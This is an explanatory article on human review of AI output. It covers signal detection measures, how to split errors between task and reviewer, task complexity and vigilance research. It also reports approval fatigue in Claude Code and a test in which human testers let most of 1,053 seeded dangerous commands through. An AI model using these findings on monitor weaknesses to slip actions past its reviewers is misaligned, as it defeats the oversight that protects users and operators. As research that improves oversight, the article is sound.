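# Task complexity and individual differences in human review of AI: which explains more of the errors, and whether to redesign the task or select the reviewers

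## What do people do when they oversee AI, and how does their review fail?

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can stop it, correct it or undo its effects. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing a system's behaviour and output with a standard, and intervening ranges from correcting one output to suspending the system. A reviewer is anyone who monitors, checks, approves or grades what an AI system does, whatever their job title (operator, overseer, rater, moderator).

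People who review AI output miss errors, and the cause may lie in the task or in the reviewer. A radiologist might sign off an AI-written report that overlooks a bleed in the brain because she had too many scans, too little time or a display that hid the doubtful region. She might also know less than her colleagues or take less care. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long tried to work out which matters more. The answer matters to hospitals, software firms and regulators because it helps determine whether to redesign the task or select reviewers differently.

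*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) observes that experts in many fields are moving from doing tasks themselves to checking an AI system's attempts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a 2026 study in which the AI company Anthropic examined millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands by itself. The top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch.

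### Four kinds of oversight task

The oldest kind of oversight is watching a stream for rare problems. For example, someone in a control room supervises a fleet of driverless cars that rarely have problems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that knowledge and a stop button are not enough for effective oversight. If the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing attention, the oversight fails, and it's hard to blame the person.

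Approving an agent's proposed actions is a newer job. In its original set-up, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked through enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users allow 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced in August 2026 that automatic screening would be the default on most of the company's plans. Digital Watch reports that experienced users had already been shifting from approving each step to interrupting when something looks odd. This turns the approval task back into a watching task.

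Reviewers check finished work later in the process. For example, a programmer might read an AI agent's change to a billing system before it goes live. The program runs and the automated tests pass, but the new code rounds each line of an invoice instead of the total. This is a silent defect, which breaks nothing visibly, so only a careful reader finds it. By Anthropic's count, business customers who switched to automatic screening released about 25% more packages of changed code, so fewer approval clicks can mean more finished work to read.

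People also grade or label outputs one by one. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists a sample solution and 82 student answers that a language model had marked. Participants had twenty minutes to find the marking errors, or under fifteen seconds an answer. Many still tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Reviewers also differ in how much they are allowed to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner. A driver who can only take or ignore one suggested route has a veto, which lets a reviewer catch an error but not repair it. A driver who picks from several routes completes the decision, and one who answers the planner's questions shapes the decision throughout.

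Gaube and colleagues describe the points at which a review can fail, using software that looks for bleeding in head scans as their running example. The display may leave out the sign of an error or show it too late. The radiologist may not notice the sign, may misread it, or may read it correctly but lack the authority or time to act. All of these failures lead to the same missed bleed, but only some depend much on who the radiologist is.

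### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to count such failures, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the oversight of AI. A reviewer either flags an item or lets it pass. Flagging an item that contains an error is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains why the share of right answers is a poor summary of these counts. Each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of wrongness. The impression is stronger on average for real errors, but the two groups overlap: some sound items look suspicious and some errors look fine. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer tells errors from non-errors. The criterion, written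 c, is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer flags anything. It is zero midway between the averages and positive for someone who wants more evidence. Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose 100 items contain 10 errors. Reviewers A and B both catch eight of them. Reviewer C catches five.

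| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | Sound items flagged (of 90) | d′ | c | Items judged correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 89 |
| B | 8 | 27 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 71 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 93 |

A and B both catch eight errors, but whoever follows up their flags must check 35 items for B and only 17 for A. B is worse at telling errors from correct items. C's sensitivity nearly equals A's, and C misses more errors only because C needs to be surer before flagging an item. Training C to recognise errors would not address this. The last column is misleading because it ranks C first and would give a reviewer who flagged nothing a score of 90, which is higher than A's.

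Is C too strict? That depends on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who design job tests for people working with AI assistants, model checking tasks in these terms too. In the standard theory the cheapest criterion is

c = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

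where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10% and equal costs this comes to about 1, which is where C already stands. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it comes to 0, and C lets far too much through. An employer who never says what a miss costs has left each reviewer to guess.

Ten errors is also a small sample for judging a reviewer. Someone who catches 65% of errors in the long run will catch eight or more out of ten about one time in four, by luck.

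A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts if 97% of them were harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't measure how well people review. Measuring the hit rate requires commands already known to be dangerous, and Anthropic ran such a test. The software blog Hyrax reports that the human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. That hit rate is very low, though it comes from a company making the case for its automatic alternative. Without the matching false alarm rate, we can't tell whether the testers had stopped seeing the danger or had just become reluctant to say no.

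This kind of decline resembles the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Researchers established it in monitoring jobs long before AI agents existed, and it depends on task design as much as on stamina. Regardless of time on watch, people also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Sensitivity and criterion can have different causes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI assistant that was right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower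 than that of people working alone. The group that got only tools showed no reliable shift. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same criterion as everyone else.

The interface shifted the participants' criterion, while knowledge was associated with the other measure. Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices goes further than their result supports. Equal average criteria don't prove that the interface shifted both groups equally, and the participants were lay people who each did twenty word puzzles.

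Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that a reliable system makes this more likely, because it is then rational for people to direct their attention elsewhere.

Proving automation bias in a particular case is harder than defining it, because someone must know what the unbiased answer would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects job candidates. The software's provider may set minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness, and it's unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept that standard. To count a reviewer's hits and misses, someone must first decide what counts as an error, which is easy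 for a rounding bug but often hard for fairness or the grade of a borderline essay.

### What makes a task complex

*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) defined complexity in a way that researchers still use. It describes any task as having a product, the acts that lead to it, and the pieces of information, or cues, that guide those acts. Component complexity is the number of distinct elements. Coordinative complexity concerns how the acts depend on one another and the order they must follow. Dynamic complexity is how much any of this changes during the work.

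Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, work through an example in which a person predicts, with help from a model, whether a defendant will reoffend. The defendant's profile has seven facts, and the model's prediction brings the number of cues to eight. The person takes three steps, making a first guess, looking at the model's prediction, and then making a final decision. Nothing changes during the task, so its dynamic complexity is zero. An explanation of the model's reasoning would count as at least one more cue, so the many designs that add explanations to make review easier also give the reviewer more to read.

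These scores are rough. Salimzadeh and colleagues count each repeated case as another step, so thirty similar predictions score 30 on coordination, although that looks more like length than interdependence. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, had a similar problem when they scored 4,238 AI-written scenarios on a combination of Wood's scheme and three later ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with text length, even after allowing for the intended level of complexity. If reviewers miss more errors in "complex" items, the length of those items may therefore be part of the reason.

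Complexity is also distinct from difficulty. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, treat complexity as a property of the task and its circumstances, and difficulty as a person's experience of them. A programmer who knows the billing system sees one familiar pattern where a newcomer must read a dozen separate facts. A change to the code is equally complex for both but much harder for the newcomer. In Beckmann and Goode's data on 294 students controlling simulated systems, the total number of variables was a poor guide to complexity. The largest number of influences on any single outcome looked more promising, presumably because people have to keep those influences in mind together.

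Complexity is only one part of an oversight task, which also includes the interface, the time allowed, the question the reviewer is asked and how common errors are. Evidence that the task matters is therefore not enough to show that complexity does. For example, the fleet monitor's job is simple by Wood's measure for hours at a time, yet people do it badly.

### What the reviewer brings

A trait is a lasting characteristic of ability or personality that a person carries from one job to the next, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness. Expertise is knowledge and skill built up in a particular field. It also lasts, but training can add to it, and it transfers poorly to other fields, so a good radiologist may be bad at reading code. States such as fatigue or boredom pass within hours or days.

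Sterz and colleagues list conscientiousness, domain expertise and exhaustion together as individual factors, alongside the system's technical design and the working environment. Someone choosing a remedy needs to treat exhaustion separately. Employers can select reviewers for traits and expertise because these last, but alertness changes from day to day, and a reviewer who is worn out on Friday may outperform colleagues after a weekend. The job itself causes many of these temporary states through long shifts, time pressure or monotony, so an error attributed to a reviewer's tiredness may stem from the task.

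An organisation whose reviewers miss errors can change the task, change who does it, or both. For the AI-marked student answers, it could give reviewers more than fifteen seconds per answer, send them only the borderline cases, or hide the AI's mark until they have chosen a mark themselves. It could also choose reviewers who know the subject well, or train its reviewers on marking errors it has already found.

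Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The user base is much the same in both cases, which hints that redesigning the task could improve review. But plans may be wrong more often than single commands, or more open to differences of taste, so the contrast doesn't show what share of missed errors comes from the task. Measuring that share requires having the same people review the same range of items, so that the variation in their results can be divided between the task and the reviewers.

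## What does it mean that the task explains more variance than the person?

Suppose a hospital gives all its reviewers the same case files. Each file is a batch of AI-written scan reports containing seeded errors, which are errors planted on purpose. A reviewer's score on a file is the percentage of those errors she catches. Scores will vary because some files are harder than others and some reviewers are better than others. The task explains more variance than the person if scores differ more from file to file than from reviewer to reviewer.

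### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + person + task + person-by-task interaction + noise

The person part is how far a reviewer's average over all files is from the overall mean, and the task part is how far a file's average over all reviewers is from that same mean. The interaction is how much better or worse a reviewer does on a particular file than you would expect from the person and task parts together, provided the difference would repeat on another day. Noise is anything that would not repeat, such as the effect of a distraction or a lucky guess.

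Suppose the overall mean score is 60%. A reviewer who usually scores 8 points above average gets a file that is 20 points harder than average. The file is full of brain bleeds, which she is especially good at spotting, so she gains 10 points. A phone call lowers her score by 5. She scores 60 + 8 − 20 + 10 − 5 = 53%.

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Each part of the sum has its own variance, called a variance component, and if the parts are unrelated the components add up to the total. They come in squared percentage points, so taking the square root gives a standard deviation in ordinary points. The hospital might find this:

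| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 400 | 20 | 40% |
| Person | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Interaction | 200 | 14 | 20% |
| Noise | 300 | 17 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 32 | 100% |

Tasks explain four times as much variance as people here, but files typically differ only twice as much as reviewers do, because variance is based on squared differences. A 10% share of the variance can also matter a good deal. In the long run, a reviewer one standard deviation above the mean catches 70% of errors, and one equally far below it catches 50%.

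If each reviewer sees each file only once, the hospital can't separate interaction from noise and can estimate only their sum, 500. To separate them, it would need reviewers to repeat equivalent files and then measure how much of an unexpected score recurs.

### Which variance is it a share of?

The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between people, and its value depends on which variance is used as the total. R Documentation's *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient (ICC)*, a manual page for statistical software, describes two versions. The unadjusted version divides the person component by the total variance, which here gives 100 / 1,000 = 0.10. The adjusted version first subtracts from the total the variance explained by the measured features of the task. If those features explained all the differences between files, the adjusted value would be 100 / 600, or 0.17.

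That 0.17 is also the correlation the hospital should expect between reviewers' scores on any two files. A reviewer's score on one file therefore only weakly predicts their score on the next.

Many studies have no separate task component. Researchers measure some feature of each task, such as its complexity, and calculate how much variance it accounts for. Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2013), in *A general and simple method for obtaining R2*, proposed a pair of measures for such models. Marginal R² is the share of the total that the measured features explain. Conditional R² is the share that the measured features and the differences between people explain together. If F is the variance that the features explain, P the variance between people and R the residual (everything left over), then

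marginal R² = F / (F + P + R)

conditional R² = (F + P) / (F + P + R)

adjusted intraclass correlation = P / (P + R)

Suppose the hospital has a complexity score that captures 300 of the 400 squared points of variance between files. The other 100 is added to interaction and noise in the residual, for a total of 600. Marginal R² is then 0.30, conditional R² is 0.40 and the adjusted intraclass correlation is 100 / 700, or 0.14. People account for 0.10 of the total variance, which is the difference between the two R² values, and for 0.14 of the variance that the complexity score does not explain.

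### The choice of cases can reverse the answer

Now suppose the hospital's software settles the easy files itself and sends the hardest ones to an outside specialist. The reviewers see only files of medium difficulty, and the task component falls from 400 to 50. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that nothing else changes.

| Source | All files | Share | Middling files only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
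| Task | 400 | 40% | 50 | 8% |
| Person | 100 | 10% | 100 | 15% |
| Interaction | 200 | 20% | 200 | 31% |
| Noise | 300 | 30% | 300 | 46% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 650 | 100% |

People now explain twice as much variance as tasks, though no reviewer has become better or worse. Statisticians call this range restriction. Restricting the range of reviewers has the opposite effect. If the hospital hired only reviewers who had passed a hard exam, the person component might fall to 25, and tasks would explain sixteen times as much variance as people on the full set of files.

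A variance share therefore describes a particular mix of tasks and people. An experimenter will find a large task component if the tasks range from very easy to very hard, and a large person component if the participants range from novices to experts. Neither result carries over to a workplace with a different mix. *partR2*, a paper on software for dividing up R², makes the same point about biology, where it says total variation is a meaningful yardstick if it represents the whole population.

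### The molecule experiment

*Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage* (Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) states outright that the task explains more variance than the person. The researchers wanted a number that would predict how much effort it takes to combine the requirements for an engineered system. They used models of molecules as a stand-in for sets of requirements, since both are networks of linked parts. Twenty-three people from Stevens Institute of Technology assembled the models in a three-dimensional computer program. Each person did ten tasks in random order, and the researchers timed each task from its start until the person had assembled the model correctly.

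The main statistical model covers 184 completion times, eight for each person. It leaves out two of the ten tasks because, years later, the researchers could no longer do the calculations for them. The best predictor of completion time was a complexity score calculated from the pattern of links in the finished assembly. The model using this score had a marginal R² of 0.625, a conditional R² of 0.678 and an intraclass correlation of 0.141. Vierlboeck and colleagues conclude that "task complexity, not individual differences, is the dominant driver of completion time variation".

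These figures divide the total variance as follows:

| Source | Share of total variance in time |
|---|---|
| Complexity score | 62.5% |
| Stable differences between people | 5.3% |
| Residual | 32.2% |

The intraclass correlation of 0.141 is people's share of the 37.5% of variance that the complexity score left unexplained, so differences between people account for only about 5% of the total (0.141 × 37.5%). This estimate is rough because the study had only 23 people, with eight tasks each. A standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.3, which is between 1.5% and 12% of the total variance. Even at the top of that range, differences between people explain far less than the complexity score does.

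Only part of the other 86% of the unexplained variance comes from the task alone, although Vierlboeck and colleagues call all of it "within-participant, task-level variation". Their model has no term for the interaction between person and task, or for each task's difficulty apart from its complexity score. The 86% therefore combines difficulty that the score missed, noise, and the tendency of particular people to be quick or slow on particular molecules. Other research on people and machines uses the same set-up. For example, Zaal, Pool and Mulder, in *Linear Mixed-Effects Models for Human-in-the-Loop Tracking Experiment Data*, treat the pilot as the only random effect when they analyse how pilots control an aircraft's roll, so any response particular to one pilot in one condition ends up in the residual.

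The model of the molecule data also gives each person a fixed number of seconds above or below the average, but real differences in speed may be proportional. Someone who is 20% slower than average takes 20 extra seconds on a 100-second task and 100 extra seconds on a 500-second task, and one fixed number cannot fit both. Some of the stable difference between people would then be counted as residual variance. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* (Johnson, 2014) shows how to calculate R² when each person has a separate slope, which here would be the rate at which their time rises with complexity. Vierlboeck and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether separate slopes change the result.

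Their abstract leads with higher figures, correlations above 0.95 between complexity and effort. They calculated these from the average time for each task, and averaging over people removes most of the differences between them. In the hospital example, averaging each file's scores over 23 reviewers would reduce the variance due to interaction and noise from 500 to about 22. Personal differences would cancel out, because everyone reviewed every file. A perfect measure of difficulty would then correlate at 0.97 with the file averages, although files explain only 40% of the variance in individual scores. On the middling files, where tasks explain 8%, the correlation would still be 0.83. For individual times in the molecule experiment, the marginal R² of 0.625 corresponds to a correlation of 0.79.

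Averaging can also mislead in ordinary software research. *Mastering Variation in Human Studies* (Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues, 2018) took 12 papers that had analysed each task separately and instead averaged their data over tasks or people. This changed the conclusions of six papers at least in part.

The experiment also measured time rather than errors, which is another reason not to apply the 62.5% to people who check AI output. The clock ran until the assembly was correct, so nobody could finish with an error. A reviewer who rushes and misses half the defects would score very well by this measure. Larger assemblies also take longer partly because there is more to move around. Vierlboeck and colleagues accept that it would be tautological to show only that complex tasks take longer. They mainly wanted to know which complexity score predicts time best, and the experiment works well for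 that purpose, since it showed that the density of links, a simpler measure, had no reliable relationship with time.

The choice of tasks and participants also favoured finding more variance between tasks than between people. The researchers picked five tasks they expected to be simple and five they expected to be complex. The participants all came from one institute, had engineering or technical backgrounds and had no experience with chemistry or molecular modelling. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of structure, but it removed differences in expertise, which may be among the largest differences between real reviewers.

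### The opposite claim

Egan (1988), an early writer on individual differences in computer use, claimed that "differences among people usually account for much more variability in performance" than differences between system designs. *Multilevel models*, a chapter of a statistics textbook for design researchers, describes a test of this claim on ten university websites. The researchers timed forty-one students as each looked for ten pieces of information, such as the timetable for a biology programme.

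People seemed to vary more than websites, with a probability of 93%. But the largest identifiable source of variation was the combination of website and search task. For example, one university might put its library on the home page while another puts it several menus down. That placement is a design choice, and if these combinations count as part of the design, the probability that people vary more than the design drops to 0.05%.

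So the answer depended on what counted as the design, and the same is true in oversight. With the same data, people may explain more than the task if "the task" means only the review software, but the task may explain more if it also includes the case on the screen. Everyone in this test was a student, and there were only ten sites, so the size of the website component is uncertain.

### When different people are good at different tasks

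The task can have a large effect on errors without changing how people rank against each other. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably the most talkative in the queue too. The psychologist David Funder uses this example in *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton. If reviewing worked this way, a hospital could identify its best reviewers by testing them all on any file.

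Person-by-task interaction means that people rank differently on different tasks. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, raters scored practising doctors' behaviour in two simulated scenarios. The average scores were 5.9 and 5.6, so the scenarios were about equally hard, and the estimated task component was zero. Yet the doctors' ranking differed considerably between the two scenarios. The choice of scenario therefore mattered a lot for an individual doctor, even though the task component didn't reflect it.

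The best-known measurements of this effect come from generalizability theory, a method for estimating how well a score on a few tasks represents performance on all tasks of that kind. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied it to schoolchildren and military personnel doing practical work. The children did tasks such as finding out which paper towel absorbs the most water. Marine riflemen gave first aid and set up helicopter landing zones, while Navy machinist's mates read gauges and operated equipment in a ship's engine room. At least two raters scored each performance.

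| Group | People | Interaction's share of total variance | Coefficient with one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science experiments | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science assessment | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The coefficient measures how dependably a score ranks people. It is the person component divided by the sum of itself and everything that disturbs the ranking, and a value of 1 would mean a perfectly dependable order. In the hospital example it is 100 / (100 + 200 + 300), the same 0.17 as before. Scoring each person on more files divides the interaction and the noise by the number of files, so with twenty files the coefficient is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.80. An employer who ranks reviewers on one or two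 files is therefore ranking them mostly by which files they got.

The raters in these studies hardly differed from one another, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough. Grading is a kind of review, and these raters used agreed criteria, such as whether a marine had completed each step of a procedure. When grading is this well specified, the person component for reviewers can come close to zero. But raters who agree can still be wrong, since people who use the same scoring guide can all overlook the same thing.

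A large person-by-task component might partly reflect the day on which people did the task, rather than a lasting pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In most of these studies each person did each task once, so a momentary lapse looks like a weakness at that task. Having two raters watch the same performance doesn't fix this, because both see the same slip. Cronbach and three colleagues raised this objection in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up article, describes it.

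Shavelson and colleagues tested 26 pupils on two science experiments in May and again in October. Stable differences between pupils made up 4% of the variance, and the interaction between pupil and experiment that held across both dates made up 32%. Another 59% came from pupils doing better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. Nearly two-thirds of what a single day's testing would have counted as interaction therefore failed to repeat. The study was small, with only two experiments, and the pupils may have changed between May and October. As Shavelson and colleagues point out, the pupils also scored high on average, which restricted their range. That helps explain why stable differences made up only 4%.

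The distinction determines whether reviewers can be matched to tasks. A hospital can give a radiologist brain scans if she is reliably good with them and poor with chest scans, but it has no basis for matching her to either if her results only vary from week to week.

Researchers disagree about what to call the stable part of the interaction. Test designers call it measurement error because it prevents one test from standing in for another. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* explains that personality researchers took over the same calculation, put situations in place of test questions, and treated the interaction as worth studying. An organisation that wants a single ranking of reviewers will see the interaction as a nuisance, while one that assigns different cases to different people will want to understand it.

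### Putting traits and situations on one scale

Personality psychologists have debated a similar claim since 1968, when Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits to be much use. His side held that the correlation between a trait and behaviour seldom exceeds 0.30, or at most 0.40, and that situations must therefore matter more. But researchers usually reported the effects of situations in other units, such as a difference between two group averages, so nobody could see which was larger.

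Funder and Daniel Ozer converted them in 1983. For two groups of equal size, if d is the difference between their averages in units of the standard deviation within each group, the equivalent correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Suppose half of a hospital's reviewers work to a tight deadline and catch 60% of errors on average, while the other half have no tight deadline and catch 68%. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 points, the standardized difference between the groups (d) is 0.8, which is equivalent to a correlation (r) of 0.37. A trait that had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of errors caught would matter just as much, in the sense that reviewers one standard deviation higher on the trait would catch 4 points more on average, and each group here is 4 points from the overall average of 64%.

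Funder and Ozer applied this sort of conversion to some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of the situation. W. W. Norton gives their results:

| Situation | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of incentive | Change of attitude | −0.36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping a stranger | −0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping a stranger | −0.38 |
| Victim isolated from the participant | Obeying an order to harm | 0.42 |
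| Authority figure close by | Obeying an order to harm | 0.36 |

These correlations are about the size that Mischel's side had treated as the low upper limit on how well traits predict behavior. A later review put the average effect of a situation in social psychology experiments at 0.21. A correlation of 0.40 is not negligible either. By one common conversion, it corresponds to being right 70% of the time when guessing would be right half the time.

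The hospital example shows a weakness in the conversion. The experimenter chooses how harsh the deadline is, and a harsher deadline gives a larger r, whereas the variation in people's traits is whatever happens to occur in the sample. The comparison is also between one feature of a situation and one trait, so it doesn't measure the whole situation against the whole person.

It does expose a mistake in the original argument. A correlation of 0.40 means that the trait explains 16% of the variance. The other 84% includes other traits, interaction and noise as well as the situation, so it can't all be attributed to the situation. Attributing the entire 86% in the molecule experiment to the task would be the same mistake.

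### Three claims that sound alike

"Individual differences don't matter much" can mean that people differ little, that they differ in ways that known traits don't predict, or that they differ but in another order on every task. Imagine three hospitals, one for each meaning, and leave noise aside:

| Hospital | Person component | Interaction | Typical difference between reviewers on one file (standard deviation) |
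|---|---|---|---|
| People differ little | 20 | 30 | 7 points |
| People differ, but traits don't predict it | 250 | 50 | 17 points |
| People differ, in another order on every file | 20 | 280 | 17 points |

When people differ little, it hardly matters who reviews a file. The molecule experiment supports this for average assembly times in one fairly uniform group. It provides no evidence about traits, because Vierlboeck and colleagues measured none. They mention spatial reasoning and working memory only as possible reasons for the differences they found.

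When traits don't predict the differences between reviewers, some reviewers may still be consistently much better than others, but a personality questionnaire or reasoning test won't identify them. Their past results on seeded errors would. *How do Task Characteristics Affect Learning and Performance?* (Macnamara and Frank, 2018) reports that ability explains on average about 28% of the differences between people in real-world performance, and practice about 12%. Each predictor leaves most of the variance unexplained, but that doesn't show that people are much the same. The figure for practice also depends on how predictable the task is. It was 26% for highly predictable activities such as running and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in flight.

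A correlation may also be weak because each reviewer handled too few cases. Suppose a reasoning test has a correlation of 0.5 with the long-run performance of the reviewers in the first hospital example. Its correlation with their scores on a single file would be only 0.20, because one file is a poor guide to long-run performance. With their averages over twenty files, it would be 0.45. Researchers who give each reviewer only one case could easily dismiss a useful test.

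In the hospital where the ranking of reviewers changes from file to file, the choice of reviewer matters as much for any one file as it does where a few people are always best, but there is no single best reviewer to hire. The person component is 20 both in this hospital and in the one where people barely differ, so a study that reports only that component cannot distinguish them. A study that reports only correlations with traits could find weak ones in all three hospitals.

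## Which features of a monitoring task change how much people miss?

The oldest research on missed signals dates from the Second World War, when British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German U-boats. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press), they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

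### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple stand-in for the radar screen. *Vigilance* (Judi See, 2014) describes it as a blank clock face with a pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the observer had to press a key. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, so 1% of the movements were signals. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. In later studies the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

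Mackworth also changed the conditions of the watch. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored detection. One group had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting for the call lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. They were told to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline.

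Klein and Feltmate conclude from this work that interruptions help and urging does not. But the telephone message was both an interruption and a plea for effort, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The danger-zone warning failed, which hints that the interruption mattered more.

These comparisons show that the schedule of a watch changes how much people miss on average, but not how much observers on the same schedule differed from one another. Comparing the effect of the task with the effect of the person requires both.

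### Signals, background and complexity

People detect some signals better than others from the start of a watch. See reports an experiment from 1976 in which observers monitored for signals that they could see, hear, or both:

| Signal | Detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 40.5% | 5.2% | 1.4 |
| Auditory | 53.4% | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| Both | 60.0% | 5.2% | 2.0 |

The false-alarm rate hardly changed, so the extra detections came from higher sensitivity, not a greater readiness to report. People also catch more signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds.

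The events between signals also affect detection, even though they need no response. According to National Academies Press, several investigators consider the event rate, the number of items per minute, probably the most powerful of these factors. When items come faster, people detect fewer signals and their detection usually declines more steeply. The effect remains when experimenters add signals to keep their share of the items constant. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, presumably because observers can no longer rest between items. This evidence suggests that someone watching an AI agent's log at 30 entries a minute would miss a larger share of the faults than someone watching at 5 a minute, even if faults were equally common in both logs.

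The evidence on complexity is much less consistent. In one well-known study, the performance of observers watching three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Later work found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which people detect fewer signals and their performance again declines over time.

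Both sets of tasks were more complex than Mackworth's clock in Wood's sense, because more displays mean more cues, but their results went in opposite directions. The results also show that the number of misses and the rate of decline are separate outcomes. An employer could stop reviewers from getting worse during a shift and still have them miss many errors throughout it.

Practice also affects how much people miss. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred practice trials until they could do a detection task automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Performance declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate effort. Person and task therefore interact, because the same display can wear down a newcomer but not a practised observer.

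### Memory and pace

In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies tried to make sense of such results by classifying the tasks. They wanted to know which tasks reduce sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, rather than make people more cautious about reporting.

Parasuraman and Davies looked first at how the observer compares things. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is in view, as when a reviewer reads an AI-edited contract beside the original. In a successive task, the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory, as when a reviewer checks an agent's commands against security rules learned in training. The other main feature was the event rate, with tasks counted as fast above about 24 items a minute. They concluded that sensitivity declines only in tasks that are both successive and fast. It seemed not to matter whether people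 watched or listened, or whether they had one source or several.

One proposed explanation is that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources. Holding a standard in memory would use more of that supply, and a fast pace would leave less time to replenish it.

Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979 with sounds. In the simultaneous version, people heard bursts of noise and had to detect the ones that contained a tone. In the successive version, they heard tones and had to detect the ones that were slightly louder than the rest. Each group heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes, and about 7% of the sounds were targets at both speeds. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only in the group with the fast successive task.

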